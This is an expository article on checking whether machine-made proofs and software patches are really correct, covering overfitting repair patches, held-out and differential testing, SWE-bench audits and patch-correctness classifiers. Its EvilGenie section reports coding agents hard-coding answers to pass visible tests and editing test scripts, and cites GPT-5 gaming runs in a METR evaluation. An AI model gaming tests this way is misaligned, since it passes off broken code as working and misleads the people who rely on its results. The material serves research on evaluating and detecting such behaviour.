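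The referees did most of their reading at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026. If all 30 attended both days and did all their reading there, they would have spent 60 person-days, or about a day and a half per solution. Each solution received two or three reports, for a total of between 78 and 117, so each report would have taken between half and three-quarters of a day.

The referees must have spent little of this time working out what the problems meant, because the authors had supplied their own solutions and an expert had already checked each one for clarity and correctness. The referees' main task was to find errors in the proofs. They often found solutions that handled the routine parts carefully but skipped over the hardest step, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A proof checker would catch gaps like these, but only after someone had translated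 the whole argument into Lean.

Expert readers did not always agree either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referee reports to build a test for automatic graders. It excluded all solutions from one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept the others only if the referees agreed on them. That left 16 of 29 or 30 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Some of the disagreements may have been only about how serious an error was, since referees could choose between minor revisions, major revisions and rejection.

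Adamczewski and Bloom point out that First Proof has to repeat this effort for every new system it tests, whereas a Lean statement needs no new review for each one.

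## Testing a program on cases it was not built to pass

A referee has to read a proof to find its errors, but anyone can run a program on a new input and look at the output. So once a program has passed its test suite, the obvious next check is to run more tests. How much these catch depends largely on who or what supplies the correct outputs.

### What the early repair tools had fixed

GenProg, the tool that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Two related tools, RSRepair and AE, had similar results. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches.

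Qi and colleagues began by rerunning the patches on the tests they had supposedly passed. For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg had reportedly fixed, no patch gave the right outputs even on those tests. Some test scripts had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and not what it printed. Wu and colleagues add that the set-up for the PHP language used the patched PHP interpreter to help check its own test results. Qi and colleagues then analysed the patches that did pass, and found or wrote a test that exposed each wrong one.

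| Tool | Defects reportedly fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Most plausible patches only removed functionality, by deleting a block of code or returning from a function early. If a function crashes on one test and no other test depends on it, deleting its contents makes the whole suite pass. Some deletions removed safety checks and created security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It did at least as well as the other tools, finding plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three.

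They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, using corrected scripts and the new tests. It produced no patches, correct or incorrect. One likely reason is that GenProg could not construct the right fix for most of these defects. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those were in GenProg's search space.

Smith and colleagues measured the same problem without reading the patches. For each student assignment, they guided the repairs with one of the two test suites and kept back the other, whose tests are called held-out tests. They made 62,240 repair attempts on 778 faulty student programs with each of two tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. Each tool found a plausible patch for just under 60% of the programs.

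The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, so at least half of the patches failed one or more. With six to ten tests in each held-out suite, a typical patch failed about two. Repair often worsened programs that had already passed most of their tests. Test suites with better coverage led to better patches. Simplifying the patches made no difference, and taking a majority vote among several patches helped very little. The students' own fixes overfitted about as much as the tools' did.

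### One faulty patch, three kinds of test

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program handled every case except one: if the third number was the median and the first was the largest, it returned nothing. GenProg, guided by the six automatically generated tests, produced this patch, which Smith and colleagues print in full:

```c
int med(int n1, int n2, int n3) {
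  if (n1==n2 || n1==n3 || (n3<n1 && n1<n2))
    return n1;
  if (n2<n1)
    return n3;
  if (n2==n3 || (n1<n2 && n2<n3) || (n3<n2 && n2<n1))
    return n2;
  if (n1<n3 && n3<n2)
    return n3;
}
```

The patched program passes all six tests, including (2, 0, 1), the one the student's program had failed. In that test the second number is smaller than the first, so the patched program returns the third number, 1, which is right. But it now returns the third number almost every time the second is smaller than the first.

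The instructor's seven tests, which GenProg had not used, expose the error. The repaired program returns 8 instead of 6 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 instead of 6 for (8, 6, 2), but passes the other five tests. The student's original program passed six, so the repair made it worse on these tests. The oracle here is the instructor, who decided what each answer should be.

If a correct reference program already exists, a computer can run it on new inputs and record the outputs as expected results. For (5, 1, 9), the reference returns 5 and the patch returns 9, so the patch fails the test. This makes it easy to produce many tests, but any peculiarity of the reference becomes part of them.

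Differential testing runs the two programs on the same inputs and searches for inputs on which they disagree. The median function only compares its inputs, so only their order matters, and three numbers can be in 13 different orders if ties are allowed. Testing one example of each order is enough to show whether the programs ever disagree. The patch disagrees with a correct program on two of the 13. Real programs rarely allow such a complete search, so finding no disagreement usually doesn't prove that two programs always agree.

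Running the same 13 cases also reveals a mistaken human judgement. Smith and colleagues print a second GenProg patch for this program, which gives the right answer in all 13 cases. They describe it as overfitting because it keeps what they call incorrect equality checks. Those checks return any number that appears twice, and a number that appears twice among three is always the median.

### When there is no oracle

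Suppose nobody has a correct median program, so the patch can only be compared with the student's faulty original. The two programs disagree on three of the 13 orders. The patch fixes an error in one of those cases and introduces errors in the other two, but the comparison alone cannot show which is which, so somebody who knows what a median is has to check.

Another option is to record the original program's outputs and require the patch to reproduce them. This preserves behaviour that was already correct, but it can also preserve the bug. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that added automatically generated tests to a repair tool's requirements. The tool broke less existing behaviour in 16 of 19 cases. For incomplete repairs, the extra tests helped in two cases and made things worse in two.

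Crashes and memory errors are wrong in almost any program, so a tester can look for them without knowing the right output. Opad, a tool that does this, rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%). It can also reject a good patch because of an older, unrelated bug, which happened at least once. It would miss the median patch, which doesn't crash. Classifiers that assess a patch from its code or behaviour can also work without a reference fix.

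Coding agents often write their own tests, so the same model writes the code and decides what counts as correct. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, two models wrote patches for software issues from a set of 449 and kept those that passed model-written tests. Of the patches kept, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. A test is no longer held out once a model can see its result and try again. When the models revised their patches in response to the test results, each ended up with 22 more patches that passed the model-written tests, but the number of wrong patches among all that passed also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o.

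### Random tests generated from the human fix

Ye and colleagues tested the reference method on a larger scale in 2021, using Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their human fixes. They generated random tests from the human fixes and ran them on 638 patches that earlier researchers had labelled by hand as correct or overfitting. According to Wu and colleagues, the tests caught 274 of the 381 patches labelled overfitting. They also rejected 16 of the 257 labelled correct. On closer inspection, ten of those 16 were mislabelled and the other six were false alarms.

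With the ten labels corrected, the check caught 284 of 391 incorrect patches (73%) and rejected 6 of 247 correct ones (about 2%). The share of correct patches was 39% before the check and 69% among the patches it kept. Nearly all the rejections (284 of 290) were justified, so a person reviewing them would have wasted little time. The false alarms came from inputs the program was never meant to handle, and from flaws or optimisations in the human fix.

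The tests took little computing. EvoSuite, one of the test generators, searched for at most 100 seconds in one set-up and 60 in another. DiffTGen, an older tool run on the same 381 patches, caught only 143, but the time limits and other details differed, so better tests don't explain the whole gap.

These are good results, but the method needs a human fix for the same bug, which benchmarks include. A developer with a new bug has no such fix, and she wouldn't need the machine's patch if she had one. The figures therefore measure how well researchers can grade repair tools on bugs that people have already fixed, and a developer using such a tool on a new bug can expect worse results.

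### Accepted patches on SWE-bench

A SWE-bench task gives a coding agent a description of a software issue and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs tests that come with the human fix, which the agent hasn't seen. Most of the later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so they first also ran the rest of each project's tests. These tests rejected 68 patches (7.8%) and needed no new oracle, since the developers had already written them.

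They then built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing. It finds functions that lead to the changed code, gives a language model the agent's patch and the human fix, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each surviving test 20 times with each patch to remove tests that fail at random. It found differences for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. On a subset of 133 patches, it found differences for 56, while two existing test generators found none.

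One such difference appeared between two patches for SymPy, a mathematics library. The library wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a user created them with automatic evaluation turned off. The human fix corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. When PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, the human version rejected it and the agent's version accepted it.

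Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 differing patches. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The developers' full test suites had already caught 11 of the 22. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which would have inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. More testing would not narrow that range much, because many issue descriptions don't specify what the program should do.

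Two further projects had language models write extra tests for the benchmark. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the new tests on both the human fix and the agents' patches, and two of them read the cases where the results differed. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and the added tests rejected 92 of the 584 previously accepted patches for those tasks. One existing test, for example, checked how a plotting library handled data missing from both inputs, but not from only one. Across SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite, they counted 345 wrongly accepted patches, including some that passed only because of the log-reading errors described earlier. Writing the tests cost about $1.60 per task, and running them took 300 hours on cloud servers.

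In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed all the tests so far, and new tests to reject them. The final suite rejected 19.8% of previously accepted patches from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The process cost $4.98 for each of the 251 tasks on which the new tests rejected a patch, or about 57 cents per rejected patch.

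That price does not include the human work. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests tied to incidental details of the human fix. They revised or removed those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15% of accepted patches.

| Check on SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches examined | Failed or behaved differently | What readers concluded |
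|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 877 | 68 (8%) | Wrong, after excluding failures about coding style |
| PatchDiff | 877 | 260 (30%) | Of 77 read: 22 wrong, 4 correct, 51 undecided |
| UTBoost's added tests | 584, all from tasks with weak tests | 92 (16%) | Tests inadequate in all 26 tasks |
| SWE-ABS's added tests | 11,041 | 2,184 (20%) | Of 100 read: all classed as some type of error |

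The last two rows of the table may look more decisive than the PatchDiff result because the readers had a different task. For SWE-ABS, two researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error rather than judging whether each patch was wrong. In their leading example, the task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The human fix also converts the password to text, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Yu and colleagues call these patches incorrect, but their summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, and Wang and colleagues might well have called the patches undecided.

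Tests that pass the human fix may also be poor at distinguishing correct from incorrect alternatives. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 619 tasks with more than 82,000 alternative patches. With the best set-up, the generated tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the human fix in 59% of tasks. The tests also classified every sampled alternative correctly in only 9% of tasks. This second target is much harder to meet, because a single misclassified patch counts as a failure. The "correct" labels also came from the original benchmarks' tests, which are imperfect.

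### Hidden tests that reject good solutions

A failed hidden test can also mean that the test is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

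In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't mention. For example, SymPy's developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

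These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI had already screened the tasks carefully when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, for a total of about 5,100 reviews. The later audit added at least 828 more. If each of the audit's reviews took half an hour, the audit required more than 400 hours of skilled work, or about five hours for every flawed task found.

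Hidden tests may not be hidden from a model trained on the human fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't clearly specified in the issue, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django's later history.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews, and identified 249 broken tasks (34% of the public tasks). In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same 286 tasks and a researcher made the final decision,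 identifying 200 broken tasks (27%).

This audit found tests that were too strict, tests that were too weak, and vague descriptions. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, so the agents missed more of the tests that let unintended solutions through. Both figures may be too low, because the engineers read only the flagged tasks, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are scarce when a test is weak.

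### Held-out tests compared with a model that reads the code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting wrong programs that contain the expected answers to the visible tests, as opposed to genuine attempts that failed. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with most of the test cases and the script that ran them, in files the agents could read and edit. They held out 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and also had language models read each problem and the final program and judge whether the solution was legitimate.

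Three commercial agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) wrote fourteen programs that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Human readers classed seven as gaming the tests and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Someone looking only for cheating would count those four as false alarms, though anyone who needs a working program would still want to catch them.

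The held-out tests also missed some unintended solutions. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test because the problems' test cases were too similar. Held-out cases drawn from the same collection as the visible ones have the same gaps. Across nine problems with faulty or arbitrary tests, three programs that gamed the visible tests also passed the held-out ones.

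The model judges did better at recognising gaming. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. On the nine problems with faulty tests, each judge raised two false alarms and missed two cases. A judge can also spot hard-coded answers in a program that fails the visible tests, where held-out tests add no information. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of gaming, and people read only solutions that at least one method had flagged, so they would not have noticed a case that every method missed.

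Checking whether an agent had touched the test files was less useful. On the problems with sound tests, Gemini deleted or changed the test script in six runs, and all six programs were correct. In most of those runs, it seems to have been tidying up.

Contest programs are short and have clear goals, so they are easier to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that in another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5 gamed 18 of 789 runs on longer tasks. GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. If those rates held across all 789 runs, the judge would catch 15 gamed runs and raise about 35 false alarms, so a person would have to read about 50 runs instead of 789.

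Held-out tests usually cost less to run than a judge, and a comment addressed to the model can't change their results. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them first in large studies, so that the judge has fewer programs to read. On the problems with sound tests, this screening would have let through the three heuristic solutions but no wrong program that had openly gamed the tests.

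## Filtering machine-made patches with automatic classifiers

The best results from extra tests depended on a human fix, which a developer with an open bug doesn't have. Wu and colleagues write that anyone checking patches in live use must replace it with something else, such as a contract, tests based on the requirements, or a maintainer's judgement. Patch classifiers are meant to work without any of these. A classifier takes a faulty program and a plausible patch and uses indirect signs to predict whether the patch is correct or overfitting, so that a developer has fewer patches to read. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argues that overfitting is unavoidable whenever a full specification is missing, and a classifier does not supply one.

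### Static, dynamic and learned classifiers

Static classifiers compare the code before and after the patch without running it. Some look for warning signs, such as deleted functionality, and another scores the code's naturalness, or how closely it resembles code that people usually write.

Dynamic classifiers run the patched program. PATCH-SIM compares execution traces, records of the steps a program takes. It assumes that a correct patch changes these steps little on tests the program already passed, and more on the test it failed. Invalidator infers properties that hold whenever the program runs its tests, and uses them to judge the patch. *Improving Patch Correctness Analysis via Random Testing and Large Language Models* (Molina, Copia and Gorla) describes FIXCHECK, which combines random testing with a language model.

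Learned classifiers use patches that people have already labelled. Tian and colleagues trained one on numerical summaries of the code. *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model* (2023) describes LLM4PatchCorrect, which instead prompts a language model with the bug description, the failing tests, execution traces, test coverage and some labelled patches from other repair tools. In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models to compare ways of representing the code, including hand-picked features, a sequence of tokens, a syntax tree, and a graph of how control and data flow through the program. The choice made little difference, as the best model of each kind was between 80% and 84% accurate.

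Two patches that Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, print in simplified form show why the task is hard. Both are for JFreeChart, a Java charting library, and both replace `!=` with `==` in a test for missing data:

```java
// Bug Chart-1: correct patch
if (dataset == null) {        // was: dataset != null
  return result;
}
int seriesCnt = dataset.getRowCount();

// Bug Chart-25: overfitting patch
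if (masd == null) {           // was: masd != null
  result = masd.getMean();
}
return result;
```

The Chart-1 patch fixes code that returned early when there was data and crashed when there was none. The Chart-25 patch introduces the same kind of error. It crashes by calling `getMean` on missing data, and returns an empty result whenever the data exists. A classifier that uses only the form of the edit has little basis for telling the two patches apart. PATCH-SIM wrongly rejects the Chart-1 patch because the fix greatly changes how the program behaves on tests it already passed.

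### Catch and loss rates on realistic patches

Williams and colleagues tested six classifiers on two sets of patches for Java bugs. Within each set, every repair tool had the same time limit and ran on the same kind of machine, so the mix of correct and overfitting patches is what a developer would get. The larger set contains 819 patches that ten traditional repair tools produced for 92 bugs, and it is the source of the 84% base rate cited earlier. The smaller set contains 170 patches that RepairLLaMA, a repair tool based on a language model, produced for 50 bugs, and 63% of these patches overfit.

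Williams and colleagues left one static classifier, MIPI, out of the comparison because it crashed on more than half of the larger set. The other five could all process the same 798 patches from that set, of which 127 were correct and 671 were overfitting. The table gives catch and loss rates calculated from the published results for four of the five. Its last column gives the odds factor, (1 − l)/(1 − c).

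| Classifier | Type | Seconds per patch | Catch rate | Loss rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Learned | 8 | 87% | 55% | 3.5 |
| Invalidator | Dynamic | 186 | 35% | 8% | 1.4 |
| Naturalness tool | Static | 7 | 49% | 46% | 1.1 |
| Tian and colleagues' model | Learned | 1 | 71% | 73% | 0.9 |

LLM4PatchCorrect increased the share of correct patches the most, from 16% to 40%. It kept about 57 of the 127 correct patches and about 87 of the 671 overfitting ones. But for 21 of the 45 bugs that had a correct patch, it discarded every correct one. Invalidator did this for only one bug. Tian and colleagues' model did no better than chance at telling correct patches from overfitting ones.

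Accuracy obscures these differences. LLM4PatchCorrect classified about 80% of the patches correctly, but a filter that rejected every patch would have been right about 84% of the time.

The results were worse on the RepairLLaMA patches. LLM4PatchCorrect caught 77% of the overfitting patches but also rejected 63% of the correct ones, so it multiplied the odds that a remaining patch was correct by only 1.6. Invalidator caught 12% and wrongly rejected 11%, and the naturalness tool caught 23% and wrongly rejected 21%, so both barely changed the odds. Williams and colleagues suggest that patches from a language model may look natural whether or not they are correct.

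Invalidator's figures may also be too favourable for live use, where there is no human fix to compare against. Williams and colleagues excluded classifiers that need a human fix, but Song and Oh say Invalidator does need one and left it out of their own comparison for that reason.

Most of the classifiers need little computing time. Tian and colleagues' model took under one second per patch, FIXCHECK took about a minute, and Invalidator took about three minutes on the larger set and more than five on the smaller. The longest run, Invalidator's on the larger set, took 41 hours on one desktop computer. The main drawback is that the classifiers discard some correct patches.

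### Reading patches in random order

A developer can also skip the classifier and read the patches in random order. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, proposed that every classifier should have to beat this. If K of N patches are correct and the developer reads n of them, the chance of meeting at least one correct patch is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

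where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all n patches are wrong.

For Chart-1, the ten repair tools produced 8 correct patches and 21 overfitting ones. If a reviewer checks them in random order, the first patch is wrong with probability 21/29, the second with probability 20/28 if the first was wrong, and so on. Multiplying five such terms gives 0.171, so checking five patches gives an 83% chance of finding a correct one. Checking six gives 89%, which passes the 85% level that Williams and colleagues use, and checking eight gives just over 95%. On average, the first correct patch comes at position (N + 1)/(K + 1), where N is the total number of patches and K is the number of correct ones. Here that is 30/9, or about 3.3.

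The classifiers' results on this bug varied widely. Williams and colleagues score a classifier by counting the overfitting patches it leaves, plus one for the first correct patch. The naturalness tool left one overfitting patch and scored 2. LLM4PatchCorrect scored 8, which is also how many patches a reviewer would have to read in random order for a 95% chance of finding a correct one. Invalidator caught none of the 21 overfitting patches and scored 22. FIXCHECK and the model by Tian and colleagues both discarded all eight correct patches.

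Of the 45 bugs with a correct patch, random reading at 95% confidence matched or beat the naturalness tool on 32 (71%), LLM4PatchCorrect on 34 (76%), Invalidator on 37 (82%), Tian and colleagues' model on 38 (84%) and FIXCHECK on 43 (96%). Williams and colleagues summarise this as random selection outperforming the classifiers in 71% to 96% of cases, which is too strong because the count includes ties. Every patch was correct for 16 of the 45 bugs, so even a perfect classifier could only have tied on those. Of the other 29, the naturalness tool beat random reading on 13, and LLM4PatchCorrect did so on 11.

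The scoring also underrates classifiers in one respect, since it assumes that the developer reads every remaining overfitting patch before reaching a correct one. But it can overrate them too. For the bug Math-80, the repair tools produced one correct patch and 47 overfitting ones, so a developer reading in random order must read 46 patches to have a 95% chance of finding the correct one. A filter that decided on each patch by coin toss would keep the correct one half the time, and would then usually leave about 25 patches to read. It would beat random reading on about half of such bugs without using any information about the patches. This may be why the naturalness tool, which barely improves the odds, won most often.

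Averaged over all 45 bugs, the best classifiers saved at most about half a patch per bug compared with random reading. At 95% confidence, random reading took 9.0 patches per bug, compared with 8.5 for the naturalness tool, 8.6 for Invalidator and 10.4 for LLM4PatchCorrect. These figures assume that a developer reads every patch if the classifier has discarded all the correct ones. On the RepairLLaMA patches, only Invalidator did better than random reading, with 2.90 patches against 2.93, and it needed more than five minutes of computing per patch.

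### Whether two patches are enough

Petke and colleagues concluded that a repair tool typically produced only two patches per bug, so a developer who reads two will usually either find a fix or know that there isn't one among them. They suggest that overfitting may therefore be less of a problem than researchers had thought. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), by contrast, had described manual inspection as potentially very slow because of the many plausible patches.

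Both descriptions can be right, because a few bugs account for most of the patches. The mean in Petke and colleagues' experiment was 6.7, more than three times the median, and both figures are for one tool at a time. After eight hours, the ten tools together had produced 100 patches for the bug Math-33, and 97 of them were wrong. Some repair tools also produce a much lower proportion of correct patches than others. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 plausible patches from the tool PraPR, of which 83 (4%) were correct.

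In the larger set, the tools produced a correct patch for only 45 of the 92 bugs. Subtracting the patches for those bugs from the total leaves about 140 to 160 overfitting patches for the other 47, or roughly three per bug. Reading three patches isn't much work, which supports what Petke and colleagues say about effort. But the developer has to reject every patch for these bugs to avoid installing a bad one, and still has no fix.

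The estimate also assumes that the reader recognises a correct patch. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%). The developers did not maintain the programs, and maintainers might agree more often.

Even a modest error rate matters. Suppose a reader always recognises a correct patch but mistakes one overfitting patch in ten for a correct one. If this reader went through the Chart-1 patches in random order and stopped at the first that seemed correct, they would accept an overfitting patch about 19% of the time. On a bug with three patches, all overfitting, they would accept one 27% of the time. The two-patch estimate measures how much there is to read, not how often the reader makes these mistakes.

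### Higher scores on other collections of patches

PRISM, Song and Oh's classifier, is designed to limit the loss of correct patches. It analyses the program before and after the patch without running it, and records changes in behaviour, such as a crash that the patch adds or removes. It then learns from labelled examples a logical rule that must keep at least 90% of the correct patches in the training data while rejecting as many incorrect ones as possible. For the two charting patches, it detects that one removes a crash and the other adds one. The analysis takes 54 seconds per patch on average, not counting the time to compile the program and run its tests.

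Song and Oh tested PRISM on 589 correct and 1,348 overfitting patches from ten repair tools. There were 213 cases in which a tool had produced a correct patch for a bug. They compared PRISM with PATCH-SIM, with a static learned classifier called ODS, and with some rules they had written by hand:

| Filter | Correct patches lost | Overfitting patches caught | Cases that still had a correct patch | Patches read per case |
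|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 213 | 2.9 |
| PRISM | 7 (1%) | 329 (24%) | 213 | 2.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 34 (6%) | 641 (48%) | 200 | 1.4 |
| PATCH-SIM | 197 (33%) | 223 (17%) | 156 | 3.1 |
| ODS | 429 (73%) | 1,071 (79%) | 69 | 1.4 |

The last column shows the number of patches a developer reads before the first correct one, divided by the number of cases that still had a correct patch. PRISM and ODS both multiply the odds that a patch is correct by about 1.3, but ODS loses two-thirds of the fixable cases and PRISM loses none. PATCH-SIM reduced the share of correct patches from 30% to 26%.

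PRISM's result is good but modest, since it saves a developer from reading about one patch in eight. A developer who cares more about time might prefer the hand-written rules, which halved the reading but lost 13 fixes. But Song and Oh based those rules on patterns that PRISM had learned, so they may work less well on new bugs. The mix of patches is fairly realistic, since 70% of them overfit and all of them came from repair tools. The time limits were less uniform than in Williams and colleagues' data, because Song and Oh ran two of the repair tools themselves and took the other patches from earlier studies.

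Fuster-Peña, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues (2025) report a more impressive score in *RePaCA*, 83.1% accuracy on a standard collection of patches. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model that reasons in writing about a patch before giving a verdict. They rewarded it twice as much for recognising an overfitting patch as for recognising a correct one, because overfitting patches had proved harder to recognise. If the standard collection is the set of 1,183 patches they describe, the published scores imply that the model caught about 86% of the overfitting patches and wrongly rejected about 21% of the correct ones.

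ComPass did better still. It trains a language model to treat differently written versions of the same code as equivalent, then to classify patches. Its scores on 2,274 patches imply a catch rate of 89% and a loss rate of 12%.

Overfitting patches make up only about half of each collection (55% for RePaCA and 49% for ComPass), so about 83% of the patches that RePaCA accepts and 89% of those that ComPass accepts are correct. If 84% of patches overfit, as in Williams and colleagues' larger set, only about 52% and 60% of the accepted patches would be correct at the same catch and loss rates. That would still exceed LLM4PatchCorrect's 40%, but a developer would have to check every patch that passed.

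The rates themselves may not hold for purely machine-made patches either. To balance its collection, *ComPass* counts 965 human fixes among its 1,169 correct patches, so only 204 came from repair tools. A classifier could do well on such data partly by learning to tell human code from machine-made code. ComPass wrongly rejected about 140 correct patches. If all of these were machine-made, it rejected 69% of the correct machine-made patches, which are the ones it is meant to keep. The true share could be far lower, but it can't be worked out from the overall scores.

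Fuster-Peña and colleagues also used a larger collection of 49,694 patches, which has the same problem in a more extreme form. According to *CCRep* (2023), people wrote almost all of the correct patches in this collection, and repair tools produced all of the overfitting ones. *ComPass* avoids the collection as too easy, noting that an earlier classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly.

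Training on labelled patches from the same project also helps. ComPass's accuracy on the JFreeChart bugs fell from 88% to 81% when its labelled training patches came only from other projects.

These results don't show what a current large language model could do. The model behind LLM4PatchCorrect in Williams and colleagues' tests has 7 billion parameters, and RePaCA's has 3 billion. *ComPass* includes a comparison with GPT-3.5, which scored 62%, but the printed prompt is confusing because the model must enter 0 in a field called `is_overfitting` if the patch is overfitting. A newer model with a clear prompt might do much better.

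### What evidence of correctness should include

PATCH-SIM's results differ widely between studies, which shows that a single test is weak evidence of a classifier's performance. According to Wu and colleagues, its original study reported that it caught 62 of 110 overfitting patches (56%) and rejected none of 29 correct ones. In the same study, it rejected 16 of 194 human fixes (8%). A later reassessment found that it caught 210 of 493 overfitting patches (43%) and rejected 3 of 10 correct ones. In Song and Oh's comparison, it caught 17% of overfitting patches and rejected 33% of correct ones.

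Wu and colleagues propose a standard record to make such differences visible. They based it on an audit of 33 studies and reports, covering both the older repair tools and coding agents. For every claim that a patch is correct, they want evaluators to state:

- where the tests came from, when someone wrote them, and what the repair system learned from them while it was working
- which behaviours the tests cover
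- where the expected outputs came from, and whether that source depends on the same model or prompt that produced the patch
- what actually ran, including skipped tests, crashes, timeouts and repeated runs
- who made the final judgement, by what rule, and where reviewers disagreed

They no longer count a test as independent evidence if the repair system received even its pass-or-fail result before choosing a patch.

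Wu and colleagues want classifier evaluations to report how many overfitting patches were caught, how many correct patches were kept and how many patches were left uncertain, rather than a single accuracy figure. They also ask evaluators to report how many patches a tool generated, how it chose among them, and what resources the checking took. Studies that use a human fix should say so, and Wu and colleagues suggest testing a method with and without the fix on the same bugs to measure how much the method depends on knowing the fix.

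Such a record would have shown that some of the highest classifier scores came from a mix of human and machine patches. But it takes work to compile, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions about patches. Wu and colleagues did not measure how consistently different people would fill it in.

Williams and colleagues, and Song and Oh, come close to this standard for classifiers, because they report correct patches lost, overfitting patches caught, and running times. But they measure a developer's effort in patches read, not minutes. Reading half a patch fewer per bug saves one minute if a patch takes two minutes to judge, but 30 minutes if it takes an hour, which could justify even Invalidator's five minutes of computing.

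## Having the developers who maintain the code review it

After the earlier checks, somebody still has to decide whether to use one of the remaining patches. In most projects this is a maintainer, a developer responsible for the code, who reviews each pull request (a proposed change) and either merges it or asks for something different. A maintainer often knows requirements that nobody wrote into the tests.

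Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, print two machine-made patches that show what a reviewer has to do. The bug is in Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript engine, where a loop copies pieces of text into an array and crashes if one is missing. Slightly simplified, the code and the patches are:

```java
// Original, run for each i from 0 to parenCount - 1
SubString sub = (SubString) parens.get(i);
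args[i + 1] = sub.toString();      // crashes if sub is null

// Patch A replaces the last line with:
if (sub != null) {
  args[i + 1] = sub.toString();
}

// Patch B replaces the last line with:
args[parenCount + 1] = new Integer(reImpl.leftContext.length);
```

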